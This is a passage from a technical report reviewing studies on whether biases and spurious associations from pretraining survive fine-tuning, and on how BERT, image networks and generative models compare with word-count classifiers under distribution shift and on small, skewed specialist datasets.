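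Even where the linear approximation holds, its features are gradients rather than word counts. Two repair records with no words in common share no features in a word-count model, but their gradients usually overlap because both texts pass through the same layers. A pretrained association with a word absent from the fine-tuning data is therefore less protected from change in BERT than in logistic regression.

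The theorem also assumes that training runs to convergence. After 39 updates, BERT's weights are still very close to their pretrained values, even in directions that the data cover, so an undertrained model can appear to have inherited biases that are hard to remove.

### Biases planted in image models

The most direct tests of whether deep networks keep such associations have used image classifiers. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and pretrained a network on the altered collection. They then fine-tuned it on other image collections, none of which contained the square, and counted how often adding the square to a correctly classified test image made the network misclassify it.

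Networks pretrained on the altered pictures made more of these errors than networks pretrained on the originals. The difference was larger when Salman and colleagues trained only the last layer than when they trained the whole network. The number of dog pictures with the square had no clear effect on how strongly the fine-tuned network reacted to it.

More natural associations also persisted after fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues pretrained a network on pictures in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people, then fine-tuned it on pictures of cats and dogs without people. People in a picture still strongly affected its predictions. Yellow circles, a feature of tennis balls, still affected the predictions of ordinary ImageNet networks after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis ball class. The circles did not affect networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

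In all these cases the fine-tuning data lacked the feature, like the word "board" in the example. When Salman and colleagues spread the yellow square evenly over the classes of the fine-tuning data, training the whole network removed the association, but training only the last layer did not fully remove it. A network pretrained on mostly old men and young women also still associated men with old age after they retrained its last layer on equal numbers of old and young faces of both sexes.

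A linear probe trains just the last layer, which can only reweight features formed in pretraining. If those features mix two attributes, such as sex and age, the last layer may be unable to separate them. A linear probe may therefore keep more unwanted associations than fine-tuning the whole model.

### How far the fine-tuning data can correct them

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pretrained one image network to tell men from women, which gave it features closely tied to sex. They also pretrained three control networks, one each to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 photographs of celebrities to detect one of 11 attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the attribute whom the classifier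 wrongly labels as having it.

After fine-tuning, the network pretrained on sex was more biased than all three controls on four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags. The effect was stronger when the attribute was closely correlated with sex in the fine-tuning data, and when it was harder to see than a person's sex. The effect shrank as the amount of fine-tuning data grew. The choice of pretrained network stopped mattering at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

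Wang and Russakovsky then tried to correct the bias by changing the fine-tuning data. In the test data, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. The table shows the results of raising that share in the fine-tuning data, using 1,024 images and MoCo, a network pretrained without labels. A higher ROC area means a better ranking of the images, and a negative difference means more false positives among men.

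| Women among people with eye bags (fine-tuning data) | ROC area | Difference in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | .88 | −.46 |
| 30% | .88 | −.27 |
| 40% | .85 | −.05 |

Reweighting the existing images helped less. Raising the share from 20% to 40% this way changed the difference from −.45 to −.17. With only 128 images, the data needed stronger changes.

These results show that a developer can often compensate for inherited bias without giving up the accuracy that pretraining brings. They don't show that fine-tuning erased the pretrained association. The fine-tuning data were skewed too, and making them less skewed would have reduced bias even in a network trained from scratch.

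Another experiment by Wang and Russakovsky is closer to the problem of a rare class that people describe in several ways. They fine-tuned networks on 128 images to recognise everyday objects. 10% of the images came from Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from many countries, and the rest came from a less varied collection. A network pretrained on ImageNet recognised 8.4% of the Dollar Street test objects, and one pretrained on more varied photographs recognised 13.1%. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, or about 13 more Dollar Street images, increased the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%. All three accuracies are low, but adding a few relevant examples helped more than pretraining on more varied photographs.

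Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent biases because they froze layers. That can't be the whole explanation, since some of the biases also survived when Salman and colleagues trained the whole network. The content of the fine-tuning data probably matters as much. The celebrity photographs always included both sexes, so the model had examples during fine-tuning that could correct the association, whereas the dog and cat pictures contained no people.

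In *SWiFT* (2025), full fine-tuning on rebalanced data made the model fairer on some datasets but less fair on others.

### The bias transfer hypothesis in text classifiers

The bias transfer hypothesis holds that social biases from pretraining, such as stereotypes, carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested it by using RoBERTa to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography without pronouns, and to decide whether a comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages is toxic.

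On the first task, they compared how often the classifier recognised the occupation of people who use "she" and people who use "he". On the second, they compared false alarms for comments that mention different groups, such as "gay" or "Jewish". They also measured the model's associations before fine-tuning, for example by comparing the probabilities of "she" and "he" in sentences about surgeons.

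Altering the model before fine-tuning changed little. Steed and colleagues applied a method for removing gender associations from the word vectors, but however strongly they applied it, the fine-tuned classifier recognised surgeons who use "he" 1.3 times as often as surgeons who use "she". After fine-tuning, a RoBERTa with random starting weights had almost the same pattern of gaps across occupations as the pretrained one, with a correlation of 0.93. On toxicity the correlation was 0.64, but this comparison is less informative because the model without pretraining was only 67.4% accurate, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained one.

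A regression also suggested that the fine-tuning data mattered more than the pretrained model's biases. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation corresponded to a 6.5% increase in the ratio of recognition rates. Reducing the model's pronoun preference by 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, about what the mitigation achieved for nurses, corresponded to a change of only 0.5%. On the toxicity task, a large increase in negative associations before fine-tuning corresponded to 3.7% more false alarms, while a 10% increase in toxic mentions of a group corresponded to 6.3% more.

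Balancing the pronouns within each occupation had little effect on the gaps in the pretrained model. It should have reduced them if the share of "she" biographies were the cause. The gaps before and after balancing had a correlation of 0.94. The correlation could be this high even if all the gaps had shrunk in proportion, but Steed and colleagues also describe their size as relatively stable. They suggest that the share of pronouns is only a rough indicator of a deeper difference in how the biographies describe men and women.

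Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) found support for this in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, where they repeated much of the study with BERT. Balancing the pronouns again failed, but removing 75 words whose vectors were close to those of "he" and "she" shrank the gap for every occupation in the pretrained model. In their abstract, they claim that even slight changes to the fine-tuning data have a significant effect, but their balancing experiment contradicts this.

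In the experiment that comes closest to the theorem, Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentions certain groups from the fine-tuning data. A model with random starting weights then lost its original pattern of false alarms (a correlation of only 0.09 with the original), while the pretrained model, RoBERTa, kept it (0.93). RoBERTa also labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, an association they suspect it picked up from insulting uses of the word on the web.

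The pretrained association therefore remained after fine-tuning on roughly 100,000 comments when none of them mentioned the group. Whether the data cover the relevant words seems to matter more than the number of documents. A dataset of 240 records covers far fewer words, so a model fine-tuned on it should keep more of its pretrained associations.

That prediction remains largely untested in text. Steed and colleagues found that changes before fine-tuning hardly matter, but their datasets had more than 400,000 biographies and almost 130,000 comments. The finding may not hold for a few hundred documents, since Wang and Russakovsky found that the choice of pretrained image network could matter with up to about 4,000 examples.

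### Tests on smaller datasets since 2025

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) report in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* that reducing bias before fine-tuning can help. They trained three generative models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. This training reduced Llama 3.1's probability of choosing the stereotyped answer from 78% to 53%. They then fine-tuned the original and altered models to classify people from short descriptions made from tables of personal data.

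One of Arzaghi and colleagues' three measures of fairness, equalised odds, adds up the differences between men and women in the true positive and false positive rates. On two large census datasets, with 22,835 and 48,842 people, this gap shrank in all six comparisons, though usually only slightly. For Llama it fell from .275 to .265 on employment, and for Gemma 2 it fell from .315 to .280 on income. Arzaghi and colleagues retrained all of each model's weights, while Steed and colleagues mostly altered the word vectors. This may explain part of the difference in their results.

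The third dataset, German Credit, is the only one close in size to the small datasets this report is about. It has 1,000 people, whom the model must classify as good or bad credit risks.

| Model | Accuracy, frozen model with logistic regression | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Gap, fine-tuned | Gap, altered and then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | .803 | .671 | .130 | .240 |
| Gemma 2 | .816 | .673 | .221 | .167 |
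| Phi-3 | .795 | .680 | .214 | .109 |

The fairness gap grew for one model and shrank for the other two, but none of the fine-tuned models had learned the task. The dataset contains 700 good risks and 300 bad ones, so always answering "good" would be about 70% accurate. All three models scored below that, even though Arzaghi and colleagues kept the version of each with the highest test accuracy. These look like failed runs, so their fairness gaps are weak evidence about what the models kept from pretraining.

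Arzaghi and colleagues suspect that the small dataset caused the low accuracy. But logistic regression on the same models' frozen features reached about 80% with the same people, compared with 73.8% on the original table. Choosing versions by test accuracy probably inflates all these scores, but the pretrained features were clearly useful, so the problem was the fine-tuning.

*How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) found that the direction of a Bengali sentiment classifier's gender bias could change with the dataset used to fine-tune the same pretrained model, which agrees with Steed and colleagues. The bias of an encoder pretrained specifically on Bengali was also easier to shift than that of a multilingual BERT, so the strength of inherited associations may depend on the model. Without fine-tuning, no new training data counteracts these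 associations, and *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that the biases of generative models carried over strongly to prompted tasks.

### Preferences that lower accuracy

Most of these studies measured social bias, meaning differences in how a classifier treats groups of people, which is a separate question from whether pretraining makes a classifier worse than a word-count model. A classifier can treat groups unequally and still be more accurate overall. In the biography study, pretraining raised accuracy from 80.4% to 86.3% but left the gaps between men and women almost unchanged. Conversely, a false association between "board" and keyboards would lower accuracy in the repair shop but do no social harm.

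A pretrained model can also keep preferences that have no social content, such as a preference for certain answer letters. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 chose answer C too often, and Llama 3 chose C and D too often. These preferences faded as the number of training examples grew, so too little fine-tuning leaves them in place. They lower accuracy when they override the content of the question.

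Other preferences seem more persistent. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested generative models for 32 cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, the study fine-tuned different pretrained models on the same instruction data. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

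None of these experiments fine-tuned an encoder on a few hundred specialist documents and measured how much accuracy it lost to associations inherited from pretraining. He et al. attributed ChristBERT's low score on disease codes to such associations but did not test that explanation separately. The theory makes them a plausible cause in some of the comparisons BERT lost, but it also predicts that they will help whenever the pretraining text used a word the same way specialists do.

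A developer can test whether harmful associations explain why BERT does worse than a word-count classifier, even without access to the pretraining data. If they do, BERT's extra errors should be concentrated in test records with words that don't appear in the training records. If BERT trails by just as much on test records whose words all appear in the training records, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as too few updates.

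## What happens outside the fine-tuning distribution

Nearly all the comparisons so far tested classifiers on documents from the same collection as their training data. Mismatch with the pretraining corpus can lower scores on such a test. A different problem arises when later documents differ from the fine-tuning data. For example, the repair shop might open a branch where technicians write "keypad" instead of "panel", or a faulty batch of panels might make key-panel repairs more common.

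### Measuring robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

A model with higher accuracy on familiar data usually also has higher accuracy on changed data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) shows that this relationship is strong for image classifiers, and judges a model by how far it lies above the trend. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the trend to models trained from scratch:

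predicted shifted accuracy = Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b)

effective robustness = actual shifted accuracy − predicted shifted accuracy

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which straightens the trend, and a and b are the fitted slope and intercept. Suppose a is 0.9 and b is −0.5. A model trained from scratch with 90% ordinary accuracy should then have 74% accuracy on the shifted data, so a pretrained model with 90% and 80% has an effective robustness of 6 points. A pretrained model with 95% and 84% gets more of the shifted data right but has no effective robustness, because a model trained from scratch with 95% ordinary accuracy would do equally well.

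The measure is meaningful only where the trend exists. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data are sometimes inversely related. On text, *GLUE-X* (2022) found a linear trend overall but an extremely weak one on the two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP.

### Familiar inputs in new proportions, and new inputs

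An in-support shift changes only how often familiar kinds of input occur, as when key-panel repairs become more common. An out-of-support shift brings in inputs that the training data could not have contained, such as records from a branch with its own vocabulary. Under the theorem on starting weights, pretraining matters only in directions the training data do not cover, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected it to help only with out-of-support shifts.

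Researchers tested this by altering ImageNet in four ways. They fine-tuned two pretrained image models and compared them with the same kind of network trained from scratch.

| Change | Type of shift | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the training pictures have a tint specific to their class, but test tints are random | in-support | close to zero |
| 500 classes are a quarter as common as the other 500 in training, and four times as common in testing | in-support | close to zero |
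| Only the test pictures have a tint | out-of-support | substantial |
| The test pictures are upside down | out-of-support | substantial |

A similar pattern appears in existing collections of sketches and artistic renditions. A classifier separated the pictures that could pass for ImageNet photographs from those that couldn't, and 55 pretrained models showed much higher effective robustness on those that couldn't. However, the groups that could pass were small, with only 162 sketches and 588 renditions. On ImageNet-V2, which was made to closely resemble ImageNet, no pretrained model gained more than 1.8 points, including one with a billion weights.

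For skewed data, the class-frequency result means that pretraining doesn't protect a classifier from a wrong base rate. If key-panel repairs rise from 6.7% of records to 30%, a fine-tuned BERT still leans against them as strongly as its training data taught it to. The developer can correct this without retraining, provided that the records within each class look the same as before:

new odds = old odds × [new share / (1 − new share)] / [old share / (1 − old share)]

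Here the odds increase by a factor of 6.0, so a record with a 30% chance of being a key-panel repair now has a 72% chance. The correction needs accurate probabilities and a good estimate of the new share.

The result means that a pretrained model loses about as much accuracy under the shift as a model trained from scratch with the same ordinary accuracy. Pretraining may still help with rare classes, because if it raises ordinary accuracy, it should raise shifted accuracy too. The skew in this experiment was mild by the standards of specialist data. With stronger skews, effective robustness was slightly negative, but the trend among models trained from scratch was too weak to support a conclusion.

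### Sixty-four pictures against a whole collection

If pretraining handles unfamiliar inputs but not skewed training data, a small, carefully balanced training set might work better than a large, biased one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by training models to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a classifier can score well by using sex as a clue but fail on blond men. They measured robustness as accuracy on the worst-performing of the four combinations of sex and hair colour.

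CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned pictures, showed little effective robustness after fine-tuning on all of CelebA. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 pictures of women and added a copy of each, edited to have the opposite hair colour. Fine-tuning CLIP on these 64 pictures gave high accuracy and more robustness than fine-tuning on all of CelebA, even though the small set contained no men. Networks trained from scratch on the edited pairs also became more robust, but were much less accurate, even with many more pairs. Balancing the two hair colours without editing any pictures also worked, but less well.

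Sixty-four labels may not be enough in other cases. CLIP started with an output layer built from the words "blond" and "non-blond", so it could presumably do much of the task before fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 small datasets drawn from a pool of 16,000 images, which a developer with only 64 labels can't do.

Pretraining and rebalancing seem to correct different errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared pretraining with retraining the last layer on data weighted equally by region, using satellite images. The two methods corrected mostly different images, and combining them gave the highest effective robustness.

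### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Pretraining can help with unfamiliar inputs only if fine-tuning preserves the useful features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) shows how fine-tuning can damage them, by analysing a network with two linear layers (an encoder and a head) trained to minimise squared error.

A minimal version has one pretrained feature that responds equally to "panel" and "keypad":

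score = v × (b₁ × panel + b₂ × keypad)

The encoder weights b₁ and b₂ both start at 1, and v is the head weight. The correct score is 2 for a record that mentions either "panel" or "keypad", but the training records only mention "panel". A linear probe keeps the encoder weights fixed and learns v = 2, so it also scores "keypad" records correctly.

Fine-tuning starts with an untrained head, say v = 0, so the score for "panel" is 0 and the error is 2. The encoder's gradient is proportional to the error times the head's weight, so the encoder gets large updates if the head grows while the error is still large. These updates change b₁ but not b₂, because "keypad" never occurs in the fine-tuning data. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 1, and training stops when v × b₁ = 2, at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The score for "panel" is now right, but the score for "keypad" is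 only 1.25, because the head has adapted to a feature that changed for "panel" and not for "keypad".

More training can't correct this, because the error on the training records is already zero. Training the head first prevents it, because fine-tuning then starts with v = 2 and no error, which leaves the encoder unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on ten shifts between image collections, such as from sketches to photographs. The averages, in percent, were:

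| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

On average, fine-tuning was about 2 points better than a linear probe on familiar data and 7 points worse on shifted data. The probe won on eight of the ten shifts, all but the two where the new pictures closely resembled the old ones. DomainNet accounts for about a third of the average gap on shifted data, with fine-tuning scoring 55.5 and the probe 79.7. Fine-tuning was also worse on DomainNet's familiar data, so that result probably involves more than distorted features.

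Stopping early didn't help much. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3, compared with 67.1 for the probe.

The measurements support the mechanism only in part. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar pictures by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted pictures by 0.0167. In the simplified network, features in directions the fine-tuning data doesn't cover don't move, but here the features of shifted pictures moved almost as much as those of familiar ones. The evidence for training the head first is stronger, since doing so reduced both movements to about a twentieth of their size and improved accuracy.

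Standard fine-tuning of BERT also starts with a random head, so the same thing could happen with text. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) reports a related effect, in which fine-tuning made language encoders worse at recognising unfamiliar text. Shi and colleagues found no gain on film reviews from training BERT's head before the rest of the model, but they tested on data similar to the training data, where Kumar and colleagues gained less than a point.

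The probe's advantage depends on good pretrained features. Kumar and colleagues found that with a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning could outperform the probe on shifted data too. Freezing the encoder may therefore be the wrong choice for specialist shorthand that BERT represents badly. Kumar and colleagues also cite an image study in which a probe could outperform fine-tuning even on familiar data when there were very few examples, but fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class. The repair shop has fewer than that for key panels, with 16 training records.

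### Film reviews, restaurants and unfamiliar text

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) make the most direct comparison on text in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They trained each classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, using either short extracts by professional critics or long reviews by the public, and tested it on both. Scores are accuracy in percent.

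| Model | Trained and tested on long | Trained on long, tested on short | Trained and tested on short | Trained on short, tested on long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 85.9 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 89.9 | 63.7 | 87.5 | 78.0 |
| Convolutional network with word2vec | 91.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 81.0 |
| BERT | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 87.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.3 | 91.0 | 95.6 | 92.8 |

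BERT lost about four points of accuracy when it was trained on long reviews and tested on short ones, or the reverse, while a word-count model lost about seven. The convolutional network trained on long reviews came within a point of BERT on long reviews but was nearly five points behind on short ones, so higher accuracy on familiar data doesn't explain all of BERT's advantage. The LSTM dropped 26 points, which shows that being small doesn't necessarily make a network more robust.

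The models differed little when the shift was smaller. Hendrycks and colleagues trained on reviews of one type of restaurant (American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese) and tested on the other three. On average across all 12 combinations, the word-count model lost 2.5 points, while BERT and the LSTM with word2vec each lost 0.8.

A classifier can also fail by assigning high confidence to texts outside its task. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the classifiers trained on short film reviews five other kinds of text, such as newsgroup posts, and treated low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar text. At a threshold that catches 95% of these other texts, the classifier based on word counts would also wrongly flag 88% of the ordinary reviews, compared with 33% for BERT. This is consistent with BERT's better recall on out-of-scope chatbot requests, although that BERT model was trained on labelled examples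 of such requests.

These results may not hold for text in general. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) contrasts them with a study of question answering that found little evidence of effective robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained their classifiers on thousands of labelled texts, so the results may not carry over to datasets with only a few hundred.

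Word-count models do worse when the words they rely on are missing. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested TF-IDF classifiers on texts without their most distinctive keywords. The area under the ROC curve fell from .904 to .751 for toxic comments and from .845 to .702 for sentiment. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), an SVM trained on 1,700 film reviews was 87.8% accurate on similar reviews, but only 79.9% on Yelp reviews, 73.2% on Amazon reviews and 62.5% on tweets. On film reviews that people had minimally rewritten to reverse the verdict, its accuracy was 51.8%, close to chance. These reviews kept most of their original words, many of which the SVM had learned to treat as evidence of the verdict.

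*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) reports that classifiers trained on a mix of original and rewritten reviews did better in almost all cases than classifiers trained on a similar number of originals. Linear models trained only on rewritten reviews were 91% accurate on rewritten reviews but only 58.3% accurate on originals.

### Learning from a few counterexamples

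Pretraining can also help with a biased dataset if the dataset contains enough exceptions to the bias. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied MNLI, a dataset where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. In most MNLI pairs that share nearly all their words, the second sentence follows from the first, so a model can learn to rely on shared words. The test set HANS contains pairs where that fails, such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists". Guessing scores about 50% on HANS.

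| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 |

The pretrained models appear to have learned at least partly from MNLI, not just from their pretraining text, that shared words don't prove that one sentence follows from another. MNLI's 393,000 pairs include 727 counterexamples, in which the sentences share words but the second doesn't follow from the first. Tu and colleagues removed training pairs in which the second sentence didn't follow, starting with those that shared the most words. When the removals reached 6.4%, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random didn't cause this drop.

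Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard this as consistent with the finding that pretraining doesn't help with biased data, despite the apparent contradiction. They argue that a pattern with very few training examples is almost out-of-support, and that pretraining helps a model generalise from those few. In their own tint experiment, effective robustness also rose when 90% of the training pictures had the tint of their class and only 10% had a random one.

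The benefit of pretraining here is encouraging for rare classes, because the network without it was trained on the same 727 counterexamples and learned nothing from them that worked on HANS. But 727 is far more than 16, and the number needed depends on the pattern. Tu and colleagues repeated the test with paraphrases, using training data that had 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings. On new pairs of that kind, BERT was 36.1% accurate and its counterpart without pretraining was 40.6% accurate. Even when trained directly on such pairs, the models needed nearly 12,000 of them to reach about 90% accuracy.

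BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. An earlier study that trained the same model for less time measured 53.8% on HANS. A developer who ends training when ordinary accuracy levels off may therefore do so before the model has learned the exceptions.

### A case where the word-count model held up better

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) compared a linear classifier based on word counts (TF-IDF) with DistilBERT on a popular collection of genuine and fake news, and found the linear classifier clearly more robust. All the genuine articles come from one news agency and the fake ones from other outlets, so a classifier can recognise the publisher's style instead of judging the content.

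Verma tested both models on a random split, on articles about topics missing from the training data, and on articles from later dates. Fake articles made up 46% of the random test set but only about 12% of the other two, so Verma also computed F1 after restoring the 46% share.

| Test articles | TF-IDF, F1 | DistilBERT, F1 | TF-IDF, share restored | DistilBERT, share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
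| Random split | .991 | .999 | .991 | .999 |
| New topics | .807 | .259 | .943 | .689 |
| Later dates | .977 | .992 | .991 | .999 |

Most of the TF-IDF classifier's drop on new topics came from the changed share of fake articles, while DistilBERT's came mostly from failure on the new inputs. Verma's figures imply that DistilBERT labelled about 77% of the genuine articles as fake, compared with 5% for the TF-IDF classifier. DistilBERT still ranked fake articles above genuine ones fairly well, but with the best possible threshold for each model, its F1 would have risen only to .802, compared with .889 for the TF-IDF classifier. DistilBERT's F1 on validation articles from the old topics was .9995, so a developer would not have seen the problem in the usual checks. DistilBERT did worse on new topics with all five random seeds.

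Verma concludes that a higher-capacity model exploits a misleading clue more efficiently. That is plausible, but the models' inputs also differed, because Verma removed punctuation and digits for the TF-IDF classifier and kept them for DistilBERT. Verma considers this an advantage for DistilBERT, but punctuation also reflects a publisher's house style, so it may have strengthened the misleading clue. DistilBERT is also a compressed model, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that compression can reduce robustness.

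Neither model had learned to recognise false claims. On an independent set of political statements, the area under the ROC curve was .562 for the TF-IDF classifier and .569 for DistilBERT, where guessing gives .5.

Gains from fine-tuning on small specialist data can shrink when the test text comes from a different source. In *What Transfers Under Source Shift?*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four generative models on 800 passages about climate risk from company reports, sorted into four uneven classes. Macro-F1 rose by 14.1 points on other company reports but by only 3.7 on a set of shorter example disclosures. The most common class made up 62% of the reports, whereas no class exceeded 31% of the disclosures, so this difference in class frequencies may explain some of the lost gain. Li and colleagues didn't test a word-count classifier.

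Pretrained encoders can also stay confident when they are wrong. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise machine-written text in nine domains and tested it on a tenth. In all ten rounds, RoBERTa did much worse on the new domain than on familiar ones. Yet it gave 99.4% of the texts a probability of being machine-written of either at most 5% or at least 95%. BERT's confidence may be a better warning of errors than a word-count model's, but it isn't reliable.

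### What a defeat on familiar data implies

If BERT is less accurate than a word-count classifier on familiar data, it will tend to be less accurate on shifted data too, but effective robustness can make up the difference. On the trend line from the earlier example, a word-count classifier with 88% ordinary accuracy would have 71% on shifted data, and a model trained from scratch with 85% would have 67%. A BERT with 85% would need more than four points of effective robustness to overtake the word-count classifier. BERT's lead over the convolutional network on short film reviews suggests that an advantage of four points is possible when the style of the text changes. If only the class frequencies change, the image experiments suggest that BERT would stay behind.

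A model that outperforms others on familiar data will not necessarily do so on shifted data, as DistilBERT's result on new topics shows. If BERT lost because it got too few updates, neither its score on familiar data nor its score on shifted data is a good guide to what pretraining can do.

None of these studies compared a well-trained encoder with word counts on a few hundred specialist documents under distribution shift, so the repair shop would have to run its own test. It could hold out all the records of one technician at a time, train on the rest, and correct the probabilities for that technician's mix of repairs before scoring. With only 20 key-panel records, the result for that class would be very noisy, but a large gap in overall accuracy would still show up. If BERT does worse than word counts on a random split but better on the held-out technicians, it is probably the better choice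 for a new branch.

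## How large generative models fare on the same kind of task

A generative model such as Llama or Claude writes text one word piece at a time, computing the probabilities for each piece from the text before it. Unlike BERT, it can classify a repair record without labelled examples, because the labels are words that also occurred in its pretraining text. Skipping fine-tuning avoids the faults in that process that caused some of BERT's poor results. But the model can then learn how a particular dataset uses its labels only from the developer's prompt.

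### Three ways to get a label

In zero-shot classification, the prompt contains the labels, usually with definitions, and the document. A program then either looks for a valid label in the model's answer or compares the labels' probabilities as the next token (a word or part of a word). Commercial services may not return all of these probabilities. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) notes that OpenAI's interface returned them for only the 20 most likely tokens.

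In few-shot classification, the prompt also contains some labelled examples. The model's weights stay the same, so the examples affect only the answers to that prompt. They usually help. In *Yuan 1.0* (2021), examples improved scores on most of the Chinese tasks tested but lowered one to near chance.

The third way is to fine-tune the model on labelled examples. Updating billions of weights is expensive, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains two small matrices, A and B, beside it:

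output = W x + (α / r) × B A x

Here x is the input to the layer, r is the inner dimension of the small matrices and α is a scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. With r = 32, A and B together have 262,144, or 64 times fewer. A variant called QLoRA also stores the frozen weights in four bits each to save memory. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the trained part still has 84 million, which is large by BERT's standards. But the model writes its label as text, so it doesn't need a randomly initialized classification head.

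### When a label has a local meaning

The labels in the GE records describe what technicians replaced, so if someone only cleaned a key panel, the record belongs under "nothing". A generative model given the label name "key-panel repair" without a definition would probably choose that label, since cleaning a faulty panel counts as repairing it in ordinary English. A word-count classifier ignores the meaning of the label names and can learn from labelled records that "cleaned" goes with "nothing".

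Halterman and Keith (2024) describe a real case of this in *Codebook LLMs*. One project that records protests in the United States includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while a widely used coding scheme excludes them from its protest class. A model that relies on the everyday meaning of "protest" can't classify these rallies correctly under both definitions.

A model may not follow classification rules even when they are written into the prompt. Halterman and Keith gave the full rules to models with 7 to 12 billion weights. One of them, Mistral-7B, labelled a sentence supporting education funding as support for welfare, although the rules exclude education from that class. On news about political violence in Pakistan, it scored best with the full rules, but it scored higher with label names alone than with names and one-sentence definitions. Fine-tuning with QLoRA on 20,978 labelled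 reports raised its weighted F1 on this task from .53 to .82. The training loss levelled off after about a tenth of those reports, so a couple of thousand might have been enough.

Better-written rules help more when the classes are similar. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme with 15 classes of political action. In this scheme, announcing a hunger strike is a threat, carrying it out is a protest, and ending it is a concession. Averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, macro-F1 was .457 with label names alone, .574 with short definitions, and .633 with examples and rules for difficult cases. An older system of hand-written rules, built for this scheme, reached .824.

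When He, Brandt and colleagues listed the same classes and rules in reverse order, 21% of the answers changed. Accuracy barely moved, from .619 to .625, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would not have noticed. A change of that size could matter a great deal for a rare class.

### Preferring a label whatever the text

Generative models can also favour some labels regardless of the document. Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, identified three such preferences in GPT-3 and similar models. The models tended to choose labels that were common among the examples in the prompt, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were frequent in the pretraining text, such as "United States" rather than "Saint Lucia".

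Skewed data makes the preference for common labels worse. If the repair shop put 12 randomly chosen records into the prompt, about five would be processor repairs, and there would be a 44% chance that none was a key-panel repair. It is safer to pick the same number of examples from each class and vary their order.

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The developer replaces the document with meaningless text such as "N/A" and records the probability of each label. Any preference that shows up can't come from the document. One simple version, which *Yuan 1.0* uses, divides each label's probability for the real document by its probability for "N/A" and picks the highest ratio. Some invented figures for one repair record show the effect:

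| Repair | Probability with "N/A" | Probability with the record | Ratio | Ratio × share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | .50 | .40 | 0.80 | .34 |
| Processor and key panel | .20 | .15 | 0.75 | .26 |
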